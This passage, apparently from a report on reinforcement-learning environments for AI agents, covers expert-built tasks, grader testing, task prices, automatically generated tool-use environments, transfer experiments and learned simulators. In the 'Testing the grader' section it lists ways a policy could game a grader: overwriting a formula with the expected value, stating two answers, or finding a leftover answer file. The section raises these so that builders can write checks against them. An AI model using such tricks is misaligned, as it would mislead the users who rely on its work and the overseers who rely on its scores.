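For GDPval, a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete each task with the files provided. Tasks received five human reviews on average. A more demanding check is a *blind solve*, in which an expert who has not worked on the task before does it. Vidgen and colleagues did this for 96 of their tasks and found minor problems with the instructions, rubric or other details in 10% of them. Reviewers had already checked these tasks several times, so doing a task can reveal problems that careful reading misses. The researchers applied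 the corrections to the rest of the dataset, but nobody blindly solved the other 384 tasks.

A task can also be specified too completely. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Real instructions are often incomplete, so an expert designing a task has to decide which gaps a competent employee could fill and which would make the task unfair.

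### Testing the grader

The policy could fake the valuation by replacing the formula in the final cell with 6.4. The spreadsheet would look right, but the valuation would not update when someone changed the sales figure. The policy could also mention both $6.4 million and $12.8 million in the note, which might pass if the judge accepts the correct one. Or it could find a copy of the answer that the builder left in a folder. An engineer would think to look for the leftover file, while an accountant is more likely to notice the overwritten formula. The engineer can then write a check that changes the sales figure and tests whether the valuation changes too.

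The builder also needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Vidgen and colleagues had experts label 747 results without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 7 of the 535 failures (1.3%) and rejected 4 of the 212 successes (1.9%). These error rates are far lower than those of the weaker medical graders, perhaps because many criteria require one definite figure or fact. However, the responses came from models that had not trained against this judge, so its error rates could be much higher during training, as with the writing judges.

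GDPval's graders compare whole pieces of work, which is less reliable than grading against strict criteria. Two experts agreed 71% of the time on whether a model's work was better than a professional's, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes GDPval and APEX-Agents as complementary, since GDPval emphasises the quality of the finished work and APEX-Agents emphasises completing long tasks under strict criteria. Strict criteria give a more consistent reward, but they miss some of what makes one professional's work better than another's.

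### Turning 100 expert judgements into a reward

Expert time is scarce, so developers want to get as much use as possible from each expert judgement. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried to do this at the investment company Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite a user's question so that a search system would find better documents.

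Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the documents they retrieved answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: preserving the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), keeping key names and other entities (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each. A rewrite with full marks except for a 1 on specificity scores 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.875. Before training, the researchers compared the judge's scores with expert labels they had held back. They then combined the rubric score with an automatic score for how well the search had found the answer:

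| Method | Answer in the top three results | Groups of rewrites with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Trained on hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Trained on a graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Trained on the graded score and the expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The rubric improved results by 6 percentage points over the hit-or-miss reward but by only about 2 over the original question. The gain hardly changed when the researchers varied the rubric's share of the reward from 15% to 45%, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

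The experiment provides less evidence about finance than its setting suggests, because Bansal and colleagues tested a single model with 1.7 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions and used no financial documents. The automatic score checks whether a retrieved passage contains a known answer, although they present the method as not needing one. They didn't compare the experts' rubric with one written by a model or a non-expert, and any search engineer might have chosen its four criteria. The results therefore support adding a rubric to the reward, but they don't show that expertise caused the improvement. In medicine, physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers.

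### Setting the difficulty

A well-made task can still be useless if the policy always fails it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A founder added that a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, unless another person has solved it blind.

One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group succeed only about 6% of the time, so the task still produces plenty of usable groups. The more likely reason for dropping it is that the policy could learn more from a harder task with the same computing power. The same person favoured including some tasks with a pass rate of zero, since the policy may learn to solve them later in training.

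When the grader requires every criterion to be met, a model often passes all of its attempts at a professional task or fails all of them. Vidgen and colleagues ran eight models eight times each on every task, producing 3,840 groups of eight attempts. Only 937 groups contained both a pass and a failure. The other three quarters would contribute nothing to a GRPO update. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and two were much weaker than the rest, so the share would be different for a current model.

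The researchers point out that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress. However, it also rewards work that nobody could use. If the policy updates the valuation spreadsheet perfectly but leaves the old value of $16 million in the note, it meets two of the three criteria and earns 0.67, even though a buyer who trusts the note could overpay by $9.6 million.

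### Quality control and prices

Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to recruit them. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the "number one bottleneck". A researcher worried about contractors who have a language model do the work. The developer may then be paying for knowledge its own model already has.

The way companies treat contractors may add to the problem. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert who worked for an AI laboratory through a broker says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that contractors went unpaid for tasks that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. This is one person's account, but those conditions would give contractors a reason to work less carefully.

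Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several interviewees. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The environment costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. If 300 tasks share that $300,000 copy, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

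The lower task prices can pay for little checking. GDPval's public tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, and grading a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86. A $200 price for a task of this length therefore can't cover having even one expert solve it blind, and Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate what such experienced people cost.

The interviews are useful because this market is mostly private, but they are weak evidence for exact figures. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and heard from nine more by text or email. Many of them sell environments and have a stake in how buyers think about price and quality. The interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their figures against contracts. Several people supported the price range, but only one gave the 70% figure. The interviews also date from early 2026, and Barber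 and Denain expected the market to change considerably within a year.

### The argument for expensive tasks

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should spend much more on each task. They work at Mechanize, which builds such tasks, so they would benefit if developers agreed.

Their argument starts from the cost of the computing power that a task uses. They valued this at $15 per million tokens, the price that the AI company xAI then charged for output from its model Grok 4. In their experience, an attempt at a demanding task took about 100,000 tokens, and they expected this to rise to 500,000 within a year. The calculation is:

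- One attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50
- One training run with 64 attempts: $7.50 × 64 = $480
- Five uses of the task: $480 × 5 = $2,400

Erdil and colleagues reasoned that spending $2,400 on computing power for a $100 task makes little sense, because a poor task wastes most of that computing power. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

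The argument shows that very cheap tasks can waste more money than they save, but it doesn't establish the right price. Suppose a $100 task wastes half of the $2,400 and a $1,000 task wastes a tenth. The cheap task then costs $2,500 in total for $1,200 of useful training, or $2.08 per useful dollar. The expensive one costs $3,400 for $2,160, or $1.57 per useful dollar. But if a $300 task wastes only 15%, the figure falls to $1.32. The best price depends on how quickly quality improves with spending, which Erdil and colleagues don't estimate.

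Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated average spending, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He estimated that training on a hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of computing power, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. He expected many tasks to be smaller than Mechanize assumed, and noted that the price of a model's output can be about three times what the computing power costs its developer. He also argued that developers can buy more computing power from an established industry, while the supply of good environments is hard to expand quickly.

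The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Greenblatt on the computing cost. In Vidgen and colleagues' tests, the model with the longest output averaged only 49,000 tokens per attempt, a tenth of Mechanize's assumption. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $47 and five uses $235. The models also processed up to 5.3 million input tokens per attempt, but much of this was the same conversation sent again at each step, which is usually much cheaper to process than new output. Erdil and colleagues also say that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with groups of 64 attempts, while DeepSeek reports only 16 per question for R1-Zero. Longer tasks could still reach Mechanize's figures.

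The price of tasks seems to fall between the two forecasts. The range of $200 to $2,000 is below the forecast of "a few thousand dollars", but if a typical task costs around $600, that forecast was about five times too high, not ten or more. The interviews took place several months before Mechanize's one-year forecast period ended, so prices may have risen since. The forecast also concerned the developers' best models, for which they may want tasks that no competitor can buy. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much, which would raise the price of a $600 task to between $2,400 and $3,000.

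### Why an environment loses value

Investors and data companies expect demand to continue. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that the data company micro1 will spend $1 billion within 12 months on company data for training agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes a smaller start-up that builds simulated jobs.

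ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, described the trade in training environments in November 2026. To teach a model to make good slides, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric. The first version often has faults, such as bugs in the copy or a rubric that rewards the wrong behaviour. Developers who buy the product later don't have to find these faults themselves, which is one reason an early customer might pay extra for exclusivity.

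Vendors can resell an existing environment at almost no cost, and some American vendors sell to Chinese laboratories. The newsletter ChinaTalk identified at least nine of them and put their sales at roughly half a billion dollars. A similar estimate is weakly sourced, since another newsletter, Roko's Basilisk, traces it to two entrepreneurs who gave Forbes a figure based on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

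An environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell quickly. Once the policy reliably treats rent and salaries as fixed costs, nearly all its attempts at the valuation succeed and it learns little more from the task. Better models also give developers a cheaper alternative to vendors. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer could eventually have GPT-6 Astra make example slides, or even build the slide-making environment.

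Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that environments have to double in difficulty every six to eight months, or become roughly three to four times as hard each year, to keep improving the leading models. He sells environments, but his estimate fits the experience of benchmark builders, whose tests also go out of date quickly. An expert could reuse the files from the valuation and make the task harder, for example by having the customer leave halfway through the year while some staff are on contracts that the company can end.

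Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises tasks chosen because leading models still fail them. This keeps easy tasks out of the product, but it can select for broken ones. OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the SWE-bench problems that its model couldn't solve consistently, so before anyone trains on a task that every model fails, someone needs to solve it without seeing the answer.

### Whether separate skills add up

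If models learn only one kind of work from each environment, and environments soon go out of date, developers may never buy enough of them to produce a generally competent worker. A person who learns about fixed costs while valuing a bakery can apply the idea to a law firm. People also learn a new employer's software and habits on the job. If language models learned like that, developers would have less need to buy separate environments for slides, spreadsheets and messaging.

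Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, gives this objection some support. He writes that reinforcement learning tends not to generalise well to situations a model hasn't seen. Chetan Rane, who heads Scale AI's environment products, told him there is proof of some generalisation "but there are fundamental limitations". Rane also sees models diverging as laboratories train them on different kinds of work. His company sells environments, though, and would sell fewer if one set of skills carried over to everything. The purchases are weak evidence of limited generalisation, since a developer might pay for direct practice even if the model could learn much of the skill elsewhere.

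The main reply is that tasks from different professions can teach the same skills. A researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills. The valuation requires the policy to act on the latest information, trace each figure to its source and leave the rest of the file unchanged. Halluminate's contract task requires much the same skills, although it produces a legal document instead of a number.

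GDPval provides a little evidence for this. OpenAI gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its work, including by converting finished files to images and looking at them. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The same habit was useful across many occupations, so a policy that learned it in one might benefit in others. But the improvement came from a prompt, and training on a few occupations might teach the habit only for those.

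Barber and Denain quote Karpathy as saying that training on many verifiable tasks led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, but he has also said that models struggle with what reinforcement learning didn't cover.

Buying skills one at a time might be worthwhile even if they transfer poorly. A thousand tasks for each of GDPval's 44 occupations, at $2,000 each, would cost $88 million, while people in those occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. A thousand tasks may be far too few for one occupation, and they would need regular replacement, but even a budget a hundred times larger would be small by comparison. This addresses the objection about cost more than the one about competence, because the model could still fail at a job for which nobody had built tasks. Researchers could test transfer directly by training a policy on some occupations and measuring how much it improved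 on others, using files, software and graders it had never encountered.

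## Tool-use environments written by programs and models

Expert-built tasks are expensive, so developers want programs and language models to write more of them. GLM-5's developers automated the work of getting old software projects to run, but people had already written the bug reports, fixes and tests. Newer pipelines also generate the software, its data, the tasks and the graders. Their developers hope that a policy trained in enough generated environments will handle new ones. They often call this environment scaling, but researchers use the term for three different things.

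### Three meanings of environment scaling

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, treat an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. The rules determine what the policy can do, how the world changes in response, what the policy sees and what feedback it gets. An airline's booking system, for example, might have tools for finding flights, reserving seats and taking payment. A developer could add to it in three ways:

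- Trajectory scaling collects more attempts at the same tasks, such as a thousand rollouts of one booking.
- Task scaling adds tasks under the same rules, such as booking for a family of five or cancelling a trip.
- Environment scaling adds different rules. The new system might release a reserved seat unless payment arrives within ten minutes, or it might handle hospital appointments with a different set of tools.

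Rewriting the booking system's code without changing its behaviour doesn't create a new environment in this sense. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference that any of a set of test policies could observe within a fixed number of steps. If the distance is zero, the policy can't tell them apart. This rules out disguised copies, but someone still has to judge which differences matter. For example, an airline with the same rules but new destinations would look different to the policy, though Zhang and colleagues would treat the destinations as a change of content.

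The position paper, which reports no experiments, argues that only environment scaling prepares a policy for unfamiliar rules, though more tasks may be enough when the rules stay the same. The distinction between kinds of scaling is most useful for interpreting experiments. A new environment usually comes with new tasks and attempts, so a study that adds environments may be measuring the combined effect of all three.

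### Puzzle generators that adjust their difficulty

A simple way to produce many tasks is to write a program that generates puzzles and checks the answers. For example, each puzzle could be to find the shortest route between two towns on a random road map. The program can compute the answer, so the reward is verifiable, and it can make the puzzle harder by adding towns. One programmer can therefore supply as many tasks as training needs.

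*RLVE* (2025) describes 400 such generators, all built by hand. Each generator makes its problems harder as the policy improves, because a fixed set would gradually become too easy to teach the policy anything.

Training on all 400 generators raised the average score of a strong reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters by 3.37 percentage points across six benchmarks. Continuing the model's original reinforcement learning added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. But the comparison favours the new generators, because the model had probably already learned much of what it could from its original tasks. Another set of suitable new tasks might also have beaten continued training on the original ones. The two runs differ in both the variety of the problems and how their difficulty changes. *RLVE* reports separately that training on more of the generators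 consistently improved reasoning, which is better evidence that variety helps.

These generators may be closer to task scaling by Zhang and colleagues' definition. If the policy only reads a puzzle and writes an answer, its available actions are the same every time. In a booking system, however, each action can change what later actions do. For example, once the policy has reserved the last seat, the next search should no longer show it.

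### How Agent-World builds an environment

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, generated nearly 2,000 environments with software of this kind. They first collected themes from existing documents. Some of these documents were specifications for online tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. Others were tool documentation from public datasets and product requirement documents, in which companies describe what a piece of software should do. The themes came largely from software that people had already decided was worth building or using.

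For each theme, an AI agent searched the web for relevant data and organised it into a database. The first version was often small and simple, so the agent expanded it over several rounds. Dong and colleagues preferred this to having a model invent the data, because the web already contains a lot of structured information.

A coding agent then wrote tools for reading and changing the database, along with tests for each tool. The researchers kept a tool if it compiled and passed more than half of its tests. This left 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, about ten per environment.

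This is a low standard, since a tool can fail four tests out of ten and still qualify. The agent that wrote the tool also wrote the tests, so both may contain the same misunderstanding. The policy may learn to work around a faulty tool during training, but it could also learn habits that fail with real software.

### How Agent-World creates and checks tasks

Dong and colleagues created tasks in two ways. In the first, a model rates how much each tool depends on the others. Looking up an order requires an order number, so the lookup tool depends strongly on the tool that creates orders, and the link between them gets a weight of 3. Weaker dependencies get a weight of 2, and unrelated tools get 1. The system builds a chain by moving randomly from tool to tool, favoring heavier links. If it had one link of each weight and chose in strict proportion to the weights, it would follow the strongest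 link half the time.

The system runs the finished chain to obtain an answer. A model then writes a request that the chain would satisfy, without naming the tools. Because the chain comes before the request, at least one sequence of actions produces the answer, provided the model has described the chain correctly.

The second method handles tasks with loops, conditions and calculations across many records. A model writes a difficult request and then a Python program that carries it out. The program's output becomes the reference answer, and the model writes another program to check the policy's answer or the final state of the database.

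Only the second method gives a verifiable reward. For the tasks based on chains, a judge model checks the response against a model-written rubric and gives the reward only if the response meets every criterion.

To remove impossible tasks, an agent attempts each one five times, and the task stays if at least two attempts succeed. If the agent's pass rate is p, the chance that a task stays is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

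The check has an 81% chance of keeping a task that the agent solves half the time, a 26% chance if the agent solves it 20% of the time, and an 8% chance if the agent solves it 10% of the time. It therefore discards many hard tasks along with the impossible ones.

Dong and colleagues gave Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong ByteDance model, ten attempts at each final task, and it solved most of them only once and some not at all. This is surprising because few tasks with a 10% pass rate should have survived the check. The agent used for the check may have been better at these tasks, or the tasks may have become harder afterwards, since the researchers also lengthened the chains and made the requests less explicit. If the tasks did become harder, passing the check is weak evidence that the final versions are possible.

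### What Agent-World's scaling test shows

The researchers first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate 40,000 rollouts from a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 5,000 generated tasks.

Dong and colleagues compared training with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score across four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

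The starting point exaggerates the effect of adding environments. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model also averages 18.4% on these four domains, so the rise includes the benefit of any training at all, possibly including imitation of a stronger model. It is also unclear from the test's description whether the number of tasks stayed fixed. If each environment came with its own tasks, the test can't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks.

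The average also depends heavily on one domain. Web search rose by 40 points, which accounts for about half of the total gain. The paper's main results show how uneven the improvement was:

| Test | Untrained 8-billion-parameter model | Agent-World model of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (in the scaling test) | 7.0% | 47.0% |
| Requests over several turns (in the scaling test) | 35.4% | 44.5% |
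| Postgres databases (in the scaling test) | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Airline customer service (in the scaling test) | 26.5% | 40.0% |
| Retail customer service | 34.0% | 72.8% |
| GitHub | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Notion | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Simpler function calls | 90.2% | 83.3% |

The scaling test left out some of the areas with the weakest results, such as GitHub and Notion, but it also left out retail, where the gain was large. On GitHub and Notion, the 14-billion-parameter Agent-World model scored no higher than the smaller one. Training on nearly 2,000 environments helped with many kinds of tool use but didn't produce general competence with unfamiliar software.

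Dong and colleagues also used the environments to look for weaknesses in the policy. They tested it on new tasks, had another model diagnose its failures, and generated more tasks like the ones it failed for further training. After two rounds, the larger model's score rose from 60.2% to 65.4% on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and from 29.5% to 38.1% on the Postgres tasks. A model from another project improved too. But these results only compare each model with itself before the extra training, so they don't show how much the diagnosis contributed. A control with the same amount of training on randomly chosen tasks would have helped to measure that.

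### Fewer environments with stricter tests

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but builds only 85 environments with 842 tools. A search agent looks for gaps in the existing collection and finds real documentation for a new environment. A coding agent writes the software, and a test agent checks that the tools match their descriptions, run, and return the expected results, and that the database changes correctly. If a test fails, the coding agent revises the software and tries again, up to a limit.

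The system also distinguishes between details users know and details they need a tool to find. Someone booking a hotel can name the city but probably not the hotel's identification number. If a task needs that number, the system first adds a tool that can supply it. A model then makes the request sound more natural by removing details the policy could work out.

Xu and colleagues compared their model with ready-made models from two other projects, AWM and EnvScaler. The table shows average scores across four benchmarks, all for versions of Qwen3-8B:

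| Training | Environments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 33.4 |

The smallest collection led to the best score, so the number of environments can't be all that matters. But the three projects also used different training methods, and the lead over EnvScaler is only 0.7 points. Imitation produced 1.6 points of EnvFactory's 4.2-point gain before reinforcement learning began.

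Such small differences may disappear when the test setup changes. Dong and colleagues also tested the AWM model on τ²-Bench, where it scored 8.2 points higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B. When Xu and colleagues ran what appears to be the same comparison, the AWM model scored 3.9 points lower. If two teams can get opposite results from the same set of environments, a lead of less than one point is little reason to choose one set over another.

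Xu and colleagues also trained models with 50, 75 and 85 of their own environments. Scores on multi-turn requests rose each time, but the second increase was smaller, which they read as a sign of diminishing returns. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so steady returns would also produce a smaller second increase.

DeepSeek's technical report for its 2025 model DeepSeek-V3.2 describes applying reinforcement learning only on synthesised tool-use tasks to a version that had finished supervised training. The model improved on τ²-Bench and two benchmarks of MCP tools. Reinforcement learning on only code and search didn't bring the same improvement. This is evidence that generated tasks can develop skills that code and search tasks don't, and it comes from a much larger model than the others. But it concerns the kind of task more than the number of environments.

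### Transfer to unfamiliar environments

If skills carried over easily, a policy might need only a few environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this by training models in one environment and testing them in four others. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft involves making items from the game Minecraft. ALFWorld is a text-based household, and BabyAI is a simple world on a grid. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

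| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model improved by about 41 points in the environment where it trained and by only 3.4 points in the others. A smaller model improved by about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the others.

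Some useful transfer is not visible in the average. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both require good search queries. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Afterwards, it searched for the important details.

Training in one environment can also hurt performance in another. The model trained in BabyAI lost almost two thirds of its original WebShop score. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the policy came to rely on the list. This habit earned rewards in BabyAI, so the training tasks could not have revealed the problem.

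Transfer between tasks in the same environment was much stronger. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. The policy performed well on harder tasks but often poorly under new rules, which supports the distinction between task scaling and environment scaling.

Training in all five environments together gave good results in each. This solves the problem only for a developer who knows in advance where the policy will be used. Adding a second environment didn't reliably improve scores in the remaining three, and sometimes lowered them. After training in TextCraft, the model scored 38.3% on WebShop, but further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0%.

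These results are compatible with Agent-World's. Five environments are far fewer than 2,000, and a policy that sees many different rules may be less likely to rely on habits learned from one environment. Agent-World's environments also resemble its main tests. In both, the policy calls named tools and reads structured results, so it had to learn new tools but not an entirely new way of acting. The actions and feedback differed much more in Xi and colleagues' experiment. Training on thousands of environments with the same kind of interface could still leave a policy unprepared for a different kind.

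### Adapting environments instead of generating them

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) proposes adapting existing environments to the policy's weaknesses. The system wraps an environment in a layer of software without changing the original code or grader. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the layer can hide the mug in a drawer so that the policy has to search for it. It can also shorten the description of the room, block certain actions, or add a second task after the first.

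A model chooses the changes after studying the policy's successes and failures, then runs the policy again to check that the new version is useful and can still be solved. In one example, the researchers specified that the policy's weakness was submitting code without running the failing test. The system added a rule that rejected any submission until the policy had run the tests.

The researchers used SWE-bench Verified to compare training on 300 adapted environments, 300 originals and 300 from SWE-smith, which generates coding tasks. The model solved 47.7% of the test problems before this training, 50.4% after training on the SWE-smith environments, 52.1% after training on the originals and 54.8% after training on the adapted ones.

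These experiments gave the policy short pieces of written advice instead of updating its weights. A system extracted the advice from rollouts, for example to run the relevant tests before and after a change. Each set of 300 environments produced only 15 pieces of advice. An environment that produces little useful advice could still be good for reinforcement learning, which can teach a policy habits that are hard to put into words.

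The ranking of the generated and original environments is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, the generated ones scored 50.1% and the originals 49.9%, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.6 points across three runs. The adapted environments led in both comparisons, but they needed extra computing power for diagnosis and testing, so the comparisons matched the number of environments but not the total computing power used.

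In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues updated a Qwen3 model's weights with GRPO. Adapted environments gave better results than the originals on three of four measures, including familiar types of ALFWorld task, where the score was 87.9% compared with 81.4%. The score on unfamiliar types was slightly lower. The experiment didn't include generated environments, so it doesn't show whether adaptation works better than generation when the weights change.

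Keeping the original grader means a model doesn't have to write a new one, but it also keeps the grader's mistakes, including the unfair tests OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A new rule about running tests wouldn't correct those mistakes.

### What people still provide

These pipelines can depend on tools that people designed and documented, even when their developers call the process fully automatic. *ASTRA* (2026), for example, claims to remove human intervention from both building and checking the data, but the part of its pipeline that produces examples for imitation starts from 19,036 tool documents, grouped into 1,585 servers, which its developers collected from online registries, internal specifications and public datasets.

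People also set the standards for quality, as Dong and colleagues did when they chose the pass marks for tools and tasks. Three human annotators merged the environments' themes into 20 categories, which the researchers used to choose a varied set of environments for diagnosing weaknesses. Most of the benchmarks used to measure progress also come from outside the pipelines. Without them, a developer might know only that the policy was improving on tasks generated by the developer's own system.

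Automatic checks are best at finding software that doesn't run or behaves inconsistently. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established, but finds much less work on measuring an environment's diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world.

Even checking whether an answer key is correct can require expertise. Suppose a model generates the company valuation task from the previous section and writes a wrong answer key because it assumes that rent and salaries fall with sales. If the checking agent makes the same mistake in two of its five attempts, the task passes. An accountant who solved the task without seeing the key would probably notice the error. Agreement between two models is therefore the weakest check on tasks where both lack the same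 professional knowledge, which are also the tasks where developers most need experts.

Zhang and colleagues accept that expert work is often the fastest way to get high-quality test environments. They think generation is most useful for producing many controlled variations cheaply. For example, an expert could build one sound valuation, and a program could change the figures, the contracts or the order in which emails arrive. The expert would need to check the rules that produce the answers, but not every version.

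### Comparing costs

None of these studies compares generated and expert-built environments at equal cost. The closest comparison, between SWE-smith and the original SWE-bench environments, matched the number of environments instead of their cost, and it tested written advice. A proper comparison would give two teams the same budget, train copies of one policy on their environments, and test both copies on work neither team had seen.

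The budget should include the cost of computing power for training, because that cost greatly reduces the advantage of cheap tasks. The earlier estimates were about $600 for an expert's task and $235 for the computing power to use it five times. At those prices, $83,500 would pay for 100 expert tasks and the training on them. If generated tasks cost nothing to create and used the same computing power, the same budget would cover about 355. Each would need to be more than about 28% as useful as an expert's task for the generated set to be more useful overall, assuming that usefulness adds up across tasks. With smaller models or shorter tasks, computing would cost less and the required usefulness would be lower.

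## Environments simulated by a learned model

The generated environments in the previous section are programs that carry out the policy's actions. Developers can instead have a language model write the response the software would have given. A model in this role is a *learned simulator*, which many papers call a world model.

### One shopping step, executed and predicted

WebShop, one of the environments in Xi and colleagues' transfer experiment, is an online shop with 1.18 million real products. A task might be to buy waterproof hiking boots in size 9 for under $80. The policy searches for "waterproof hiking boots", and the shop's code returns matches from the product database. The policy opens a pair that costs $75. If the shop doesn't stock them in size 9, the page has no button for that size. When the policy buys something, a program compares the purchase with the request and calculates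 the reward.

A learned simulator of a shopping site uses the task, the earlier pages and the latest action to generate a plausible next page, without a product database. The page may show a brand, a price and a row of sizes for boots that don't exist. If the policy clicks on size 9, the simulator has to predict the result from the preceding text alone. Some simulators also predict the reward, so they can be wrong about both what happened and whether the task succeeded.

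The simulator can also respond differently to the same action. If size 9 is in stock in one rollout and sold out in another, GRPO gives the first rollout a higher advantage because of luck. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping earlier tool calls and their responses in the simulator's prompt.

### How DreamGym works

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, describe DreamGym, a system from Meta that trains a policy inside a simulator. The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that learned from records of real attempts. It represents a web page as a short list of its elements and leaves out the underlying code. Each step works as follows:

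1. The system searches a store of past experience for steps that resemble the current one.
2. The simulator reads these examples along with the task, the attempt so far and the policy's action.
3. It reasons in writing about what the action would do, then predicts the next page and the reward. The reward is 1 if the policy has completed the task and 0 otherwise.

The store starts with real records, and the system adds simulated attempts during training. This keeps the examples close to what the policy currently does, but the system could later reuse a simulated mistake as an example to follow.

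The same model writes new tasks by varying existing ones. It starts from tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts, which are the ones the policy solves about half the time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues treat mixed results as a sign that a task is possible but challenging. That would be true in a real shop, but in DreamGym the simulator decides which attempts succeed, so a request for a product that doesn't exist could also get mixed results.

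Removing any of these parts lowered the success rate on WebShop, from 63.9% for the full system to 59.2% without the stored experience, 57.3% without new tasks and 55.8% without the written reasoning.

### DreamGym's results and the real data behind them

The researchers trained three policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average success rates in percent for imitation and for GRPO. A transition is one action and its result, and an attempt often has about ten transitions. ALFWorld is the text-based household from the previous section, and WebArena consists of realistic working websites.

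| Training | Real transitions for the policy | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in the simulator | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in the simulator, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

With simulated experience alone, the policies nearly matched real training on WebShop and fell behind on ALFWorld, where they did no better than imitation.

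The figure of zero leaves out the real data used to train the simulator. That data came from 3,600 attempts on WebShop, 5,200 on ALFWorld and 4,800 on WebArena. At ten steps per attempt, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 transitions per benchmark, about half of what training in the real environment used. Much of it came from people, expert demonstrations or the best agents on a public leaderboard, so it contained better behaviour than a small policy would produce on its own. But a simulator trained on only 10,000 real transitions was still enough to train a policy that succeeded more than half the time on WebShop. Developers can also reuse existing records for many policies.

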